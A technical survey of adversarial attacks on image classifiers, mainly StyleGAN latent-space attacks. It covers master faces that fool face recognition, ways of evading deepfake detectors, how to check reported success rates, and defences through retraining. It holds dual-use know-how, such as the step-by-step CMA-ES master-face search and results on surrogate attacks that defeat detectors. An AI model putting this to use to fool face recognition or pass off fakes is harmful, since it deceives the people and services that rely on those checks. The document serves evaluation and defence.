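In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, LGC's average $L_2$ change after 10,000 queries is 12.8, compared with 77.9 for CGBA, the pixel attack from which it takes the semicircular search. The paper highlights this sixfold reduction, but ordinary HSJA reaches 21.6, so LGC improves on the best competing attack by a factor of 1.7.

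For StyleGAN, the idea is most useful when the attacker has to preserve a photograph. It makes no difference for a generated face whose code is known, because then $x = G(z_s)$ and the formula reduces to $G(z)$. For a photograph, the output is no longer an image the generator made. After a large change, such as a turned head, subtracting the old face and adding the new one could leave a faint trace of the old outline.

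### Searches guided by scores

Some researchers have used a recogniser's match scores to evolve *master faces*, StyleGAN faces that the recogniser matches to many different people. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) states the goal as

$$\max_z \sum_{I \in \mathcal{D}} f\big(M(G(z)),\, M(I),\, \theta\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of face photographs, $M$ computes an embedding, and $f$ is 1 if two embeddings are similar enough to pass the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

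*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) searches for such a face with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. CMA-ES draws a group of codes from a normal distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best. The version in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) works as follows:

1. Draw 22 random codes and generate a face from each.
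2. Compare every face with all the photographs in a collection, using two recognition systems, and average the match scores.
3. Save the best face of the round.
4. Let CMA-ES propose 22 new codes based on the scores, and repeat.
5. After the last round, return the best face saved.

With 1,000 photographs, each round takes 22,000 comparisons per system. A login page that compares one face with one account wouldn't provide these. The attacker would more likely run the search on a recogniser they own and hope the face also works on others. The 2022 paper found that such attacks generalise only to a limited extent.

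CMA-ES is also poorly suited to W+. It keeps a table of how each pair of numbers in the code varies together, which has about 262,000 entries for a 512-number code and 85 million for a 9,216-number W+ code. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) notes that CMA-ES also performs worse in large spaces, and adds a neural network to guide the search.

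Score-guided searches for ordinary misclassifications have mostly used smaller generators. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* evolves codes of 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for small object images. Its more successful scoring rule is

$$\big(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\big) + \big(1 - p_k\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the class the generator was asked to draw. The first part rewards hesitation between two classes, and the second rewards a low probability for the intended one.

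The reported 35% success rate for digits is the share of successful attacks among all 1.5 million images generated during the searches. The share of searches that succeed could be much higher, so the two figures aren't comparable. The paper also counts an image as an attack when the classifier's prediction is ambiguous, and this rule may well produce digits that people can't read either.

Software testers look for ambiguous images to find where a classifier's boundaries lie. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses StyleGAN to find images that a classifier scores nearly equally for two chosen classes, without limiting how far the image changes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mix two latent codes and use binary search to find the boundary, much like the first bisection in Latent-HSJA. On digits, clothing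 and small object images, this method revealed more faults than randomly varying how strongly they pulled codes towards the average, and its test images were more varied and more often valid.

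## Checking that a reported success is real

A latent search can change a face's age, sex or identity, so the classifier's new answer may be correct for the final image. The first check is therefore whether the true label has stayed the same. If the image now shows something else, it isn't an adversarial example, however natural it looks. The remaining checks cover realism, how the paper counts successes, and whether the images still fool the classifier after someone saves and uploads them.

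*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, turns several of these checks into a definition. The classifier must have labelled the original image correctly. The changed image counts only if people most often give it the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a set tolerance of the rating for ordinary images. The definition needs an original, so it excludes images that a generator makes from scratch. For those, the tester can only state which label was intended and ask people whether the image fits it.

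### The true label

Song and colleagues had five paid workers label each attacked digit by majority vote. The workers saw ten images at a time and could choose any of the possible labels, or "N/A" if an image didn't look legitimate or fit no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority matched the known label 99.6% of the time, so few of the failures can be due to careless workers.

On one certified classifier, 86.6% of the attacked digits passed this check, but only 48.3% of the 1s did. The overall rate can therefore be high even when most of the reported successes in one class are failures. Song and colleagues don't report how people labelled digits that the generator drew before the search, so it isn't clear whether the search spoiled the 1s or the generator was already bad at drawing them.

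The voting rule also affects which images are accepted. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, so the stricter standard of Brown and colleagues, which requires every judge to agree, would reject many images that a majority accepts. If 60% of people read a smudged digit as intended, it passes a majority vote of five 68% of the time, but a unanimous vote only 8% of the time. If 90% do, the figures are 99% and 59%. Because a majority vote accepts ambiguous images and a unanimous vote rejects many clear ones, it is best to report how the votes were split.

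*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) retrains the generator to fool the classifier, which makes the check even more important. A generator trained to draw a 3 that the classifier reads as an 8 could draw an actual 8 instead, so the paper counts a success only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wanted and people still see the intended digit.

For StyleGAN, Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 attacked images of scenes and objects. The majority gave the correct label for 98.7% of the images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise. This is good evidence for scenes, since a few small steps are unlikely to turn a bedroom into a bridge. But they didn't repeat the study for their gender classifier attack, which sometimes changed the face's apparent gender. A proper check would be to show the original and attacked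 faces to different groups of people. The attack has failed if people's answers change along with the classifier's.

Checking identity requires a different question, because workers can't name a stranger but can judge whether two faces show the same person. The test should include pairs of ordinary photographs, some of one person and some of two different people, to measure how often the workers are wrong.

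This check is particularly important for Latent-HSJA, the hard-label attack by Na and colleagues, because it starts from the target person's own face, so classifying the image as the target is initially correct. As the attack moves the image toward the source, it becomes adversarial only when people stop seeing the target in it. Na and colleagues measured similarity to the source but not to the target, so their results don't show when this happens.

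They also don't say how often a code close to the source's still gave an unacceptable image. One possible reason for these failures is that their distance measure rescales all the numbers in W+ to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally, although a change in the coarse layers affects the face far more than a change of the same size in the fine layers. A tester therefore still needs to look at the image when the latent distance is small.

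A test of a forensic classifier needs the identity check only if the attacker has to keep using one face.

### Realism

Li and colleagues showed each of 100 people 100 sets of images. Each set contained an original StyleGAN face and three attacked versions, one from their latent search and two from pixel attacks. Asked to choose the version most similar to the original, the participants picked the one from the latent search all 10,000 times.

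The comparison was easy for the latent version to win because the pixel attacks left plainly visible noise. It might well have lost to one of Carlini and Farid's images, in which only the lowest-order bits of some pixels had changed.

The participants were also judging similarity rather than realism, so they would choose a slightly speckled copy of the original over a flawless portrait of somebody else. The result is cleaner than data from people usually are. If participants had clicked at random 1% of the time, they would have chosen the noisy images about 67 times.

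Shamshad and colleagues asked about realism directly, but one of their two tests also used noisy images for comparison. Ten people picked the most realistic image from each of 50 sets of four. They chose the photograph-guided latent attack 61% of the time, the text-guided one 37.8%, FGSM 1.2% and PGD never. This shows that the latent images look more realistic than noisy ones, but they could still look artificial.

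The other test is more informative, because participants labelled individual images as real or fake:

| Generated faces | Share that participants took for real |
|---|---|
| Unmodified StyleGAN2 faces | 81% |
| Attacked, with a photograph as guide | 72% |
| Attacked, with text as guide | 69% |

Compared with the unmodified faces, which are the right baseline, the attacked faces made people suspicious 9 to 12 percentage points more often. But there were only 25 unmodified faces, and 9% of 25 is about two, so the difference could be due to which faces were chosen. The text-guided attack also requested features such as purple hair or a mohawk, which might make people suspicious even without an attack. Testing faces with the same edits but no attack would separate the effect of the edits from that of the attack.

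Shamshad and colleagues don't report what share of the real photographs participants judged to be real. If it was 82%, participants could hardly tell an ordinary StyleGAN2 face from a photograph, and the attack made the faces easier to recognise as fake. If it was 98%, participants were already recognising many of the unmodified faces as fake.

Poursaeed and colleagues ran a similar test on scenes and objects, with 2,400 images per group. Workers judged 74.7% of unmodified StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered styles. With groups this large, chance could easily explain the 0.4-point drop for noise but probably not the 3.9-point drop for styles. They don't give a figure for photographs either.

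Fazlija and colleagues argue that none of the earlier human studies, including the one by Song and colleagues, offers statistically significant evidence about how noticeable the changes are. A small study that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect one. They therefore set the largest acceptable difference in advance, at 0.2 points on the rating scale. They also screen participants for colour blindness and check that participants understand the task and pay attention.

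One study tested six attacks on 346 people, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and all six failed. None used StyleGAN, so the result doesn't show that StyleGAN attacks would fail too, but it is a good reason not to accept from a few examples that an attack's images look natural. OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so an automatic screen can catch some failures but can't replace the human test.

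### What the automatic scores miss

Many papers report only automatic scores, and Fazlija and colleagues list the one by Na and colleagues among them. These scores can differ from human judgments. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, FGSM scored better than the latent search on SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity (0.926 versus 0.891), but no participant chose an FGSM image. LPIPS matched the participants' choices, but it also has weaknesses.

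LPIPS averages differences over the whole picture, so a small but glaring fault barely affects it. A blemish that covers 1% of a portrait and has a local distance of 2 adds only about 0.02 to the score. LPIPS also doesn't show whether a change affects the correct label, since repainting the wall behind a woman could give the same distance as making her look like a man.

FID uses only the mean and spread of the features in each set of images. If each image had only one feature, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in the two sets, it would be

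$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

FID can be nearly the same for an attack that changes every image slightly and one that changes a few images drastically. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attack shifts every image by 0.13, the FID is about 0.017. If it shifts 1% of the images by 5 and leaves the rest alone, the FID is about 0.016. The first attack might be invisible, but the second ruins the faces it changes. FID also doesn't depend on which image came from which original, so it could stay the same even if an attack turned every man into a woman and every woman into a man.

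Identity similarity compares the embeddings that a face recogniser computes from two faces. Recognisers learn to ignore lighting, hairstyle and background, so the score can stay high when any of these looks wrong. It can also be wrong about identity itself, as in Tang and colleagues' attack on FaceNet. Interpreting the score requires knowing what matching and non-matching faces typically score. If two photographs of the same person typically score 0.8, a similarity of 0.8 is reassuring when strangers score 0.2, but much less so when they score 0.7. Na and colleagues don't report these values.

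### Counting the successes

If a paper doesn't leave out the images that already fooled the classifier, the reader can correct the success rate from the error rates before the attack, $e$, and after it, $s$:

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

The corrected success rate is the share of correctly labelled images whose label the attack changed, assuming that the images that were already mislabelled stayed that way. For example, Shamshad and colleagues report 89% success for one latent attack on Wang's classifier, which was 81% accurate before the attack. If the test set was half photographs and half generated faces, and all the errors were on generated faces, the classifier already labelled 38% of those faces as real before the attack, and the corrected success rate would be 82%. If none of the errors were on generated faces, it would remain 89%.

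When Song and colleagues tested transfer, they first removed the images that people hadn't labelled as the intended class. One certified classifier misclassified 22.9% of the rest, but it also misclassified 4.2% of ordinary digits, so the attack accounts for about 19 percentage points of the error rate.

A perfect success rate also leaves some uncertainty. In a timing test by Shamshad and colleagues, their photograph-guided attack succeeded on all 100 samples. An attack that works 97% of the time would also succeed on all 100 in about one experiment out of 20. If a program restarts failed searches from a new latent code, as Song's does, the paper should include the number of starts it needed.

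Latent-HSJA's 100% success rate is built in, so its real result is the distance from the source. To get a meaningful success rate, a tester could ask people at what similarity they recognise the source person, then report the share of images that reach that similarity within a fixed number of queries. Average similarity doesn't show this share, because a few excellent images can offset several bad ones.

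### Saving, resizing and compressing

An attack usually works on the generator's direct output, in which colour values are decimal numbers. Saving the output as an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, and a platform may then resize and compress the file. Any of these steps can undo the attack. The tester should save each image, load it again and repeat the classification, then do the same after resizing and after JPEG compression at several quality settings.

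JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* that it can significantly weaken adversarial faces. To counter this, they shrink the image during the search and enlarge it again afterwards, which smooths out the changes that JPEG would remove. A latent change to the jaw or the lighting is already smooth, so it should survive better than pixel noise.

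Changes to the noise inputs may not survive JPEG compression, because the fine levels that worked best for Li and colleagues are the ones it is most likely to damage. Their attack did survive being shrunk from 1,024 pixels to about 300, but the classifiers did this to every image and the search had taken it into account.

There seem to be no published measurements of how well StyleGAN latent attacks survive JPEG compression. The closest evidence comes from *Beauty and the Beast* (2026), which changes photographs through a latent space to stop diffusion models from swapping the faces in them. The protection still worked after blurring and JPEG compression, and it did better than a competing method designed to be robust. The paper tested only one kind of latent change, against a face-swapping model rather than a classifier, so its conclusion that latent changes are "inherently robust" is too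 broad.

Compression strength and format matter too. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed attacked face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. With conventional formats, compressing to a smaller size removed far more of the attack, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case. The researchers' own trained compressors removed less of it, and file size made little difference to them. Ordinary uploads are much larger, so these results can't be applied directly to a social network. But they show that a claim that an attack survives compression should name the format and the file size or quality setting.

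Compression also affects forensic classifiers when there is no attack. *ForensicsForest Family* (2023) tested several detectors of generated faces, and all of them got worse as JPEG compression increased. A test of whether an attack survives compression therefore needs unattacked fakes that have gone through the same processing. Suppose that compression lowers the pass rate of attacked faces from 100% to 70% and raises that of ordinary fakes from 5% to 40%. The correction above then gives the attack a success rate of only 50% after compression.

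### A checklist for reading a claim

The table shows these checks applied to Na and colleagues' claim that Latent-HSJA has a 100% success rate at fooling a classifier of 307 celebrities within 20,000 queries.

| Question | Latent-HSJA on 307 celebrities |
|---|---|
| Did people confirm the true label? | No. The search starts from the target's face, and nobody checked when it stopped looking like the target. |
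| Did people judge the realism? | No. The paper relies on similarity scores and mentions some unacceptable images without counting them. |
| What do the scores compare? | The attacked face with a reconstruction of the source photograph, which leaves out the inversion error. |
| Was the classifier right at the start? | Not necessarily. A photograph and its reconstruction only had to get the same label, and the classifier gets 12% of its validation photographs wrong. |
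| Could the attack have failed? | No. The real result is an average similarity of 0.819 after 20,000 queries. |
| Does a simpler attack do as well? | With enough queries, yes. The ordinary pixel search reaches 0.895. |
| Do the images survive processing? | Partly known. Five runs on Clarifai's live service worked with whatever processing it applies, but there was no separate test of resizing or JPEG. |

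The experiment shows that the search can bring a face much closer to the source while the classifier still labels it as the target, but not that this label is wrong. Na and colleagues could easily test this by showing people the final faces next to photographs of both celebrities and asking which celebrity they see in each.

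## Using latent attacks to harden a classifier

If an image passes these checks, the classifier's developer can add it to the training data with its correct label. This works like adversarial training with pixel noise, except that the new images can also differ from ordinary ones in pose, lighting or colour.

### The training loop

1. Draw latent codes and generate images with known labels.
2. Attack the current classifier and keep the images that fool it.
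3. Remove any that look unnatural or now show something else.
4. Train the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images.
5. Attack the retrained classifier and repeat.

If $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $c$ for the correct label, the training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(F_\theta(x),\, c)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[J(F_\theta(G(w^*)),\, c)\big]$$

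Here $J$ is the classification loss, $x$ an ordinary image and $w^*$ the code that the attack reaches from a random start $w$. Because $w^*$ depends on $\theta$, the developer has to rerun the attack as the classifier changes. A fixed set of attacked images soon becomes easy for the classifier, even if it still fails on new ones.

The third step keeps wrong labels out of the training data. If an attack makes a man's face look like a woman's and the developer adds the image to the training data as "man", the classifier learns a mistake. A forensic classifier avoids this problem because the correct label for a generated image is always "fake".

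### What latent training achieved

Poursaeed and colleagues tested this loop in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*. They trained on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images and varied the attacks by changing StyleGAN's layers in small groups, such as layers 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. They used only attacked images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches can produce unrealistic images.

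| Task | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Gender from faces (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Small object images (CIFAR-10) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 67.9% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

(The last row uses the SPADE generator instead of StyleGAN.)

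The paper doesn't specify whether the attacked images in the "after" column came from a new search against the retrained classifier. Since the original search ran until the classifier made a mistake, an accuracy of 78.4% means that either a new search had a step limit or the images were made for a different version of the classifier. If they were made for a different version, the retrained classifier may only have learned to recognise images like those it was trained on.

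Possible errors in the training labels also weaken the result for faces. Poursaeed and colleagues state that style changes don't alter labels such as gender, but some of their attacks did.

The small gains on ordinary images are unusual, since training on pixel noise reduced accuracy on LSUN to 81.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gains to their images staying close to natural photographs. However, they didn't compare their method with training on the same number of unattacked StyleGAN images, so the extra data alone may explain them. They also point out that an earlier StyleGAN-based method, by Gowal and colleagues, could do worse than random sampling.

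Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on images from the attack by Song and colleagues. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 13–16% to 84–86%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. They blame the drop on the quality of Song's images. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because people often couldn't recognise the attacked 1s.

### Attacks the classifier hasn't seen

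A developer can't train on every attack, so it matters whether training on one kind also helps against other kinds. The next table shows accuracy on LSUN for classifiers trained in different ways. Spatial attacks warp the image, recolouring attacks change its colours, and perceptual attacks limit the change in a network's features instead of in the pixels.

| Trained on | Ordinary images | Latent attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
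|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training on PGD, spatial or recolouring attacks gave little protection against most of the others. Latent training helped against all four unseen attacks, but so did perceptual training. On the three attacks that neither classifier had trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the latent-trained classifier averaged 46.5% and the perceptual one 43.0%. These averages are 52% and 59%, respectively, of the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. Latent training's main advantage over perceptual training is therefore that the classifier remains accurate on ordinary images.

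### Why a pixel guarantee doesn't cover a turned head

The classifier trained on PGD classified only 6.3% of the latent images correctly because its training covered only small pixel changes. A certified defence's guarantee is mathematically sound, but it also covers only small pixel changes.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get that label, no change with an $L_2$ norm below

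$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. This certified radius comes from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example of a head turned by three pixels, colour values along the edge of the hair dropped by 0.8. If this happens in 200 rows of a 224-by-224-pixel portrait, with three colour values per pixel, 1,800 values change. The $L_2$ change is

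$$0.8 \times \sqrt{1800} \approx 34$$

or 29 times the certified radius. Three values changing by 0.8 would already exceed the radius, as would brightening the whole picture by one of 255 levels, which gives an $L_2$ change of 1.52. To cover the turned head at the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation of nearly 15, which would drown the picture completely.

The classifier may still be right outside the radius, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Even within the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the smoothed classifier mislabels the turned head, it can certify that wrong label for every image within the radius.

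Poursaeed and colleagues tested a certified ImageNet classifier that used randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$. Its accuracy on the 400 images for each type of attack fell sharply but stayed well above zero. If the search had continued until the smoothed classifier failed, accuracy would have been near zero, so the images were probably made to attack an undefended classifier. An attack aimed at the smoothed classifier could lower its accuracy further.

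Smoothing may work especially poorly for forensic classifiers, because they rely on faint traces that the added noise could easily hide. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically changes a colour value by about 100 levels out of 255. Carlini and Farid still suggested testing both smoothing and adversarial training on these classifiers. They doubted that adversarial training alone would be enough, because it gives only limited robustness on ordinary image classification, which they consider an easier task.

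### Retraining a forensic classifier

The three-pixel generator shows what latent training might do to a forensic classifier. All of its images satisfy $2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 = 0$, whereas photographs usually give a clearly negative value. To resist every latent attack, the classifier has to ignore everything the latent code can change, which leaves only this trace. A classifier with the logit

$$2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + 1$$

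gives every generated image a logit of 1, so no latent code can make it answer "real".

But this classifier is easier to fool with pixel noise than the first forensic classifier in the earlier example. From the image (1, 1, 0), an $L_2$ change of 0.33 reaches its boundary, compared with 0.82 for the first. Changing the generator's weights, as Abdullah and colleagues did, could also remove the trace. A developer should therefore repeat the pixel attacks after latent training and include attacks that alter the generator. Real classifiers may not behave this way. When Zhou and colleagues retrained forensic classifiers on latent attacks from a diffusion model, the classifiers got better at detecting images from other generators.

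How much retraining helps also depends on whether the defender or the forger acts first. Carlini and Farid contrast a social network that checks profile pictures as people upload them with a fact-checking organisation that examines old news photographs. The social network has to deploy its detector first, so a forger can adapt a generator to it and needs only one attack that works. The fact-checkers act after the forger, so they can train on images from the generators and attacks that existed when the forgery was made.

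This second case suits adversarial training. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reports that adversarial training made detectors more robust when the training and test images came from the same distribution, and fact-checkers can try to assemble a matching training set. But if the social network then deploys the retrained detector, forgers can adapt to it again. Carlini and Farid expect the forger to have the advantage over hours or days and the defender over months or years. Most people see a social media post within hours, so the defender's advantage may come too late.

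### Keeping the weights secret

An operator can make it harder for attackers to adapt by not releasing the detector's weights. Carlini and Farid don't consider this a sufficient defence, because a defence should work even when the attacker knows its general design, and because their surrogate attack didn't need the target's weights.

There is also evidence that keeping the classifier secret helps. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* that typical attacks often transfer poorly because detectors differ in architecture, preprocessing and training images. In *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images from diffusion models, every attack based on a single surrogate left at least one of the other six detectors almost unaffected.

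Attackers can improve their chances by combining surrogates. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) attacked four detectors with pixel noise of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the average AUC on 1,500 images. "Processed" means they shrank the images to 75% of their size and saved them as JPEGs at quality 50 to imitate a social media upload.

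| Attack | Unprocessed | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| One surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Three surrogates | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing during the search | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One noise pattern for all images, from three surrogates | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The exact values are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.14 for three surrogates, 0.02 with random resizing, and 0.37 for the shared pattern. All three are still worse than guessing. But the four detectors were trained on the same image collection, so the surrogates were more like the target than most attackers' surrogates would be.

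*RAID* also tested its attacks on detectors that weren't used to create them, including five that were trained independently. With noise of up to 16 levels, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for one of the five and from 0.78 to 0.15 for another. The other three started between 0.70 and 0.89 and ended between 0.56 and 0.67, so keeping a detector secret would have protected some of the five much better than others.

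Both studies also altered the real photographs to make them look fake, which lowers the AUC further than an attacker who uploads only fakes could. For example, Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE, a commercial detector with private weights, and its AUC on 200 images fell from 0.99 to 0.77. But on one of the two image collections, HIVE still caught 82% of the attacked fakes at its recommended threshold. The attack there mainly made it flag real photographs, which doesn't help someone trying to pass off a fake. With weaker noise, of up to 4 levels, HIVE caught 72% of the fakes.

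In a small test on 50 fakes in *RAID*, the attack reduced HIVE's detection rate from 60% to 44%. Sightengine, another commercial service, detected 66% of the same fakes before the attack and none afterwards.

An operator should keep the classifier's weights private, since latent attacks succeed far less often without them. But the protection depends on how closely the private detector resembles public ones. The operator can measure the protection before deployment by building attacks against public surrogates and testing them on the private detector.

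### How robust current detectors are

Pixel attacks with access to the weights defeat almost any current detector that has no specific defence. In *RAID*, adversarial noise of up to 8 levels per pixel reduced the AUC of all seven detectors to 0.03 or less. Random noise of the same size did little damage, so the drop came from how the attack chose the noise, not from a general loss of image quality.

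Some newer detectors need no training. They pass an image through the autoencoder of a diffusion model and classify it as generated if the reconstruction is very accurate. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three of these detectors by adding noise that makes the image harder to reconstruct. They used 300 fakes and 100 photographs and altered only the fakes. Noise of up to 3 or 4 levels generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below.

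Secrecy does little to protect these detectors, because the autoencoders are usually public and the attack also worked across different autoencoders. One detector, RDD, has an optional second score based on how well the diffusion model removes noise from the image's code. This score became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, so combining different tests may help.

Other defences have produced promising results, but mostly against attacks that weren't designed for them. Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP network in one detector with a version trained to resist pixel noise. This raised the detector's AUC under their strongest attack from 0.00 to 0.72, but lowered its AUC on unattacked images from 0.91 to 0.84. They describe the attacks as the same ones they had used on the undefended detectors, so an attack aimed at the new network might do better. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated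 Image Detection for Free* (2025) tested a defence called TRIM on four detectors, using two adaptive attacks designed to get around a simpler defence. Under these attacks, the undefended detectors scored between 0 and 31 out of 100, and those with TRIM scored between 58 and 99.

None of these recent studies tests a search in StyleGAN's latent space. The attack that Demchenko and colleagues call a latent-space attack changes pixels to move the autoencoder's code. The replication by Shahjahan and colleagues comes closest, but its attacks change StyleGAN2's weights.

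Mavali and colleagues consider attacks tied to particular GANs less relevant to detectors of diffusion images, and argue that simpler pixel attacks are often more effective. But all five attacks they compared changed pixels, so their results don't show how well a latent search would have worked. A detector that resists all five could still misclassify a face after StyleGAN turns the head.
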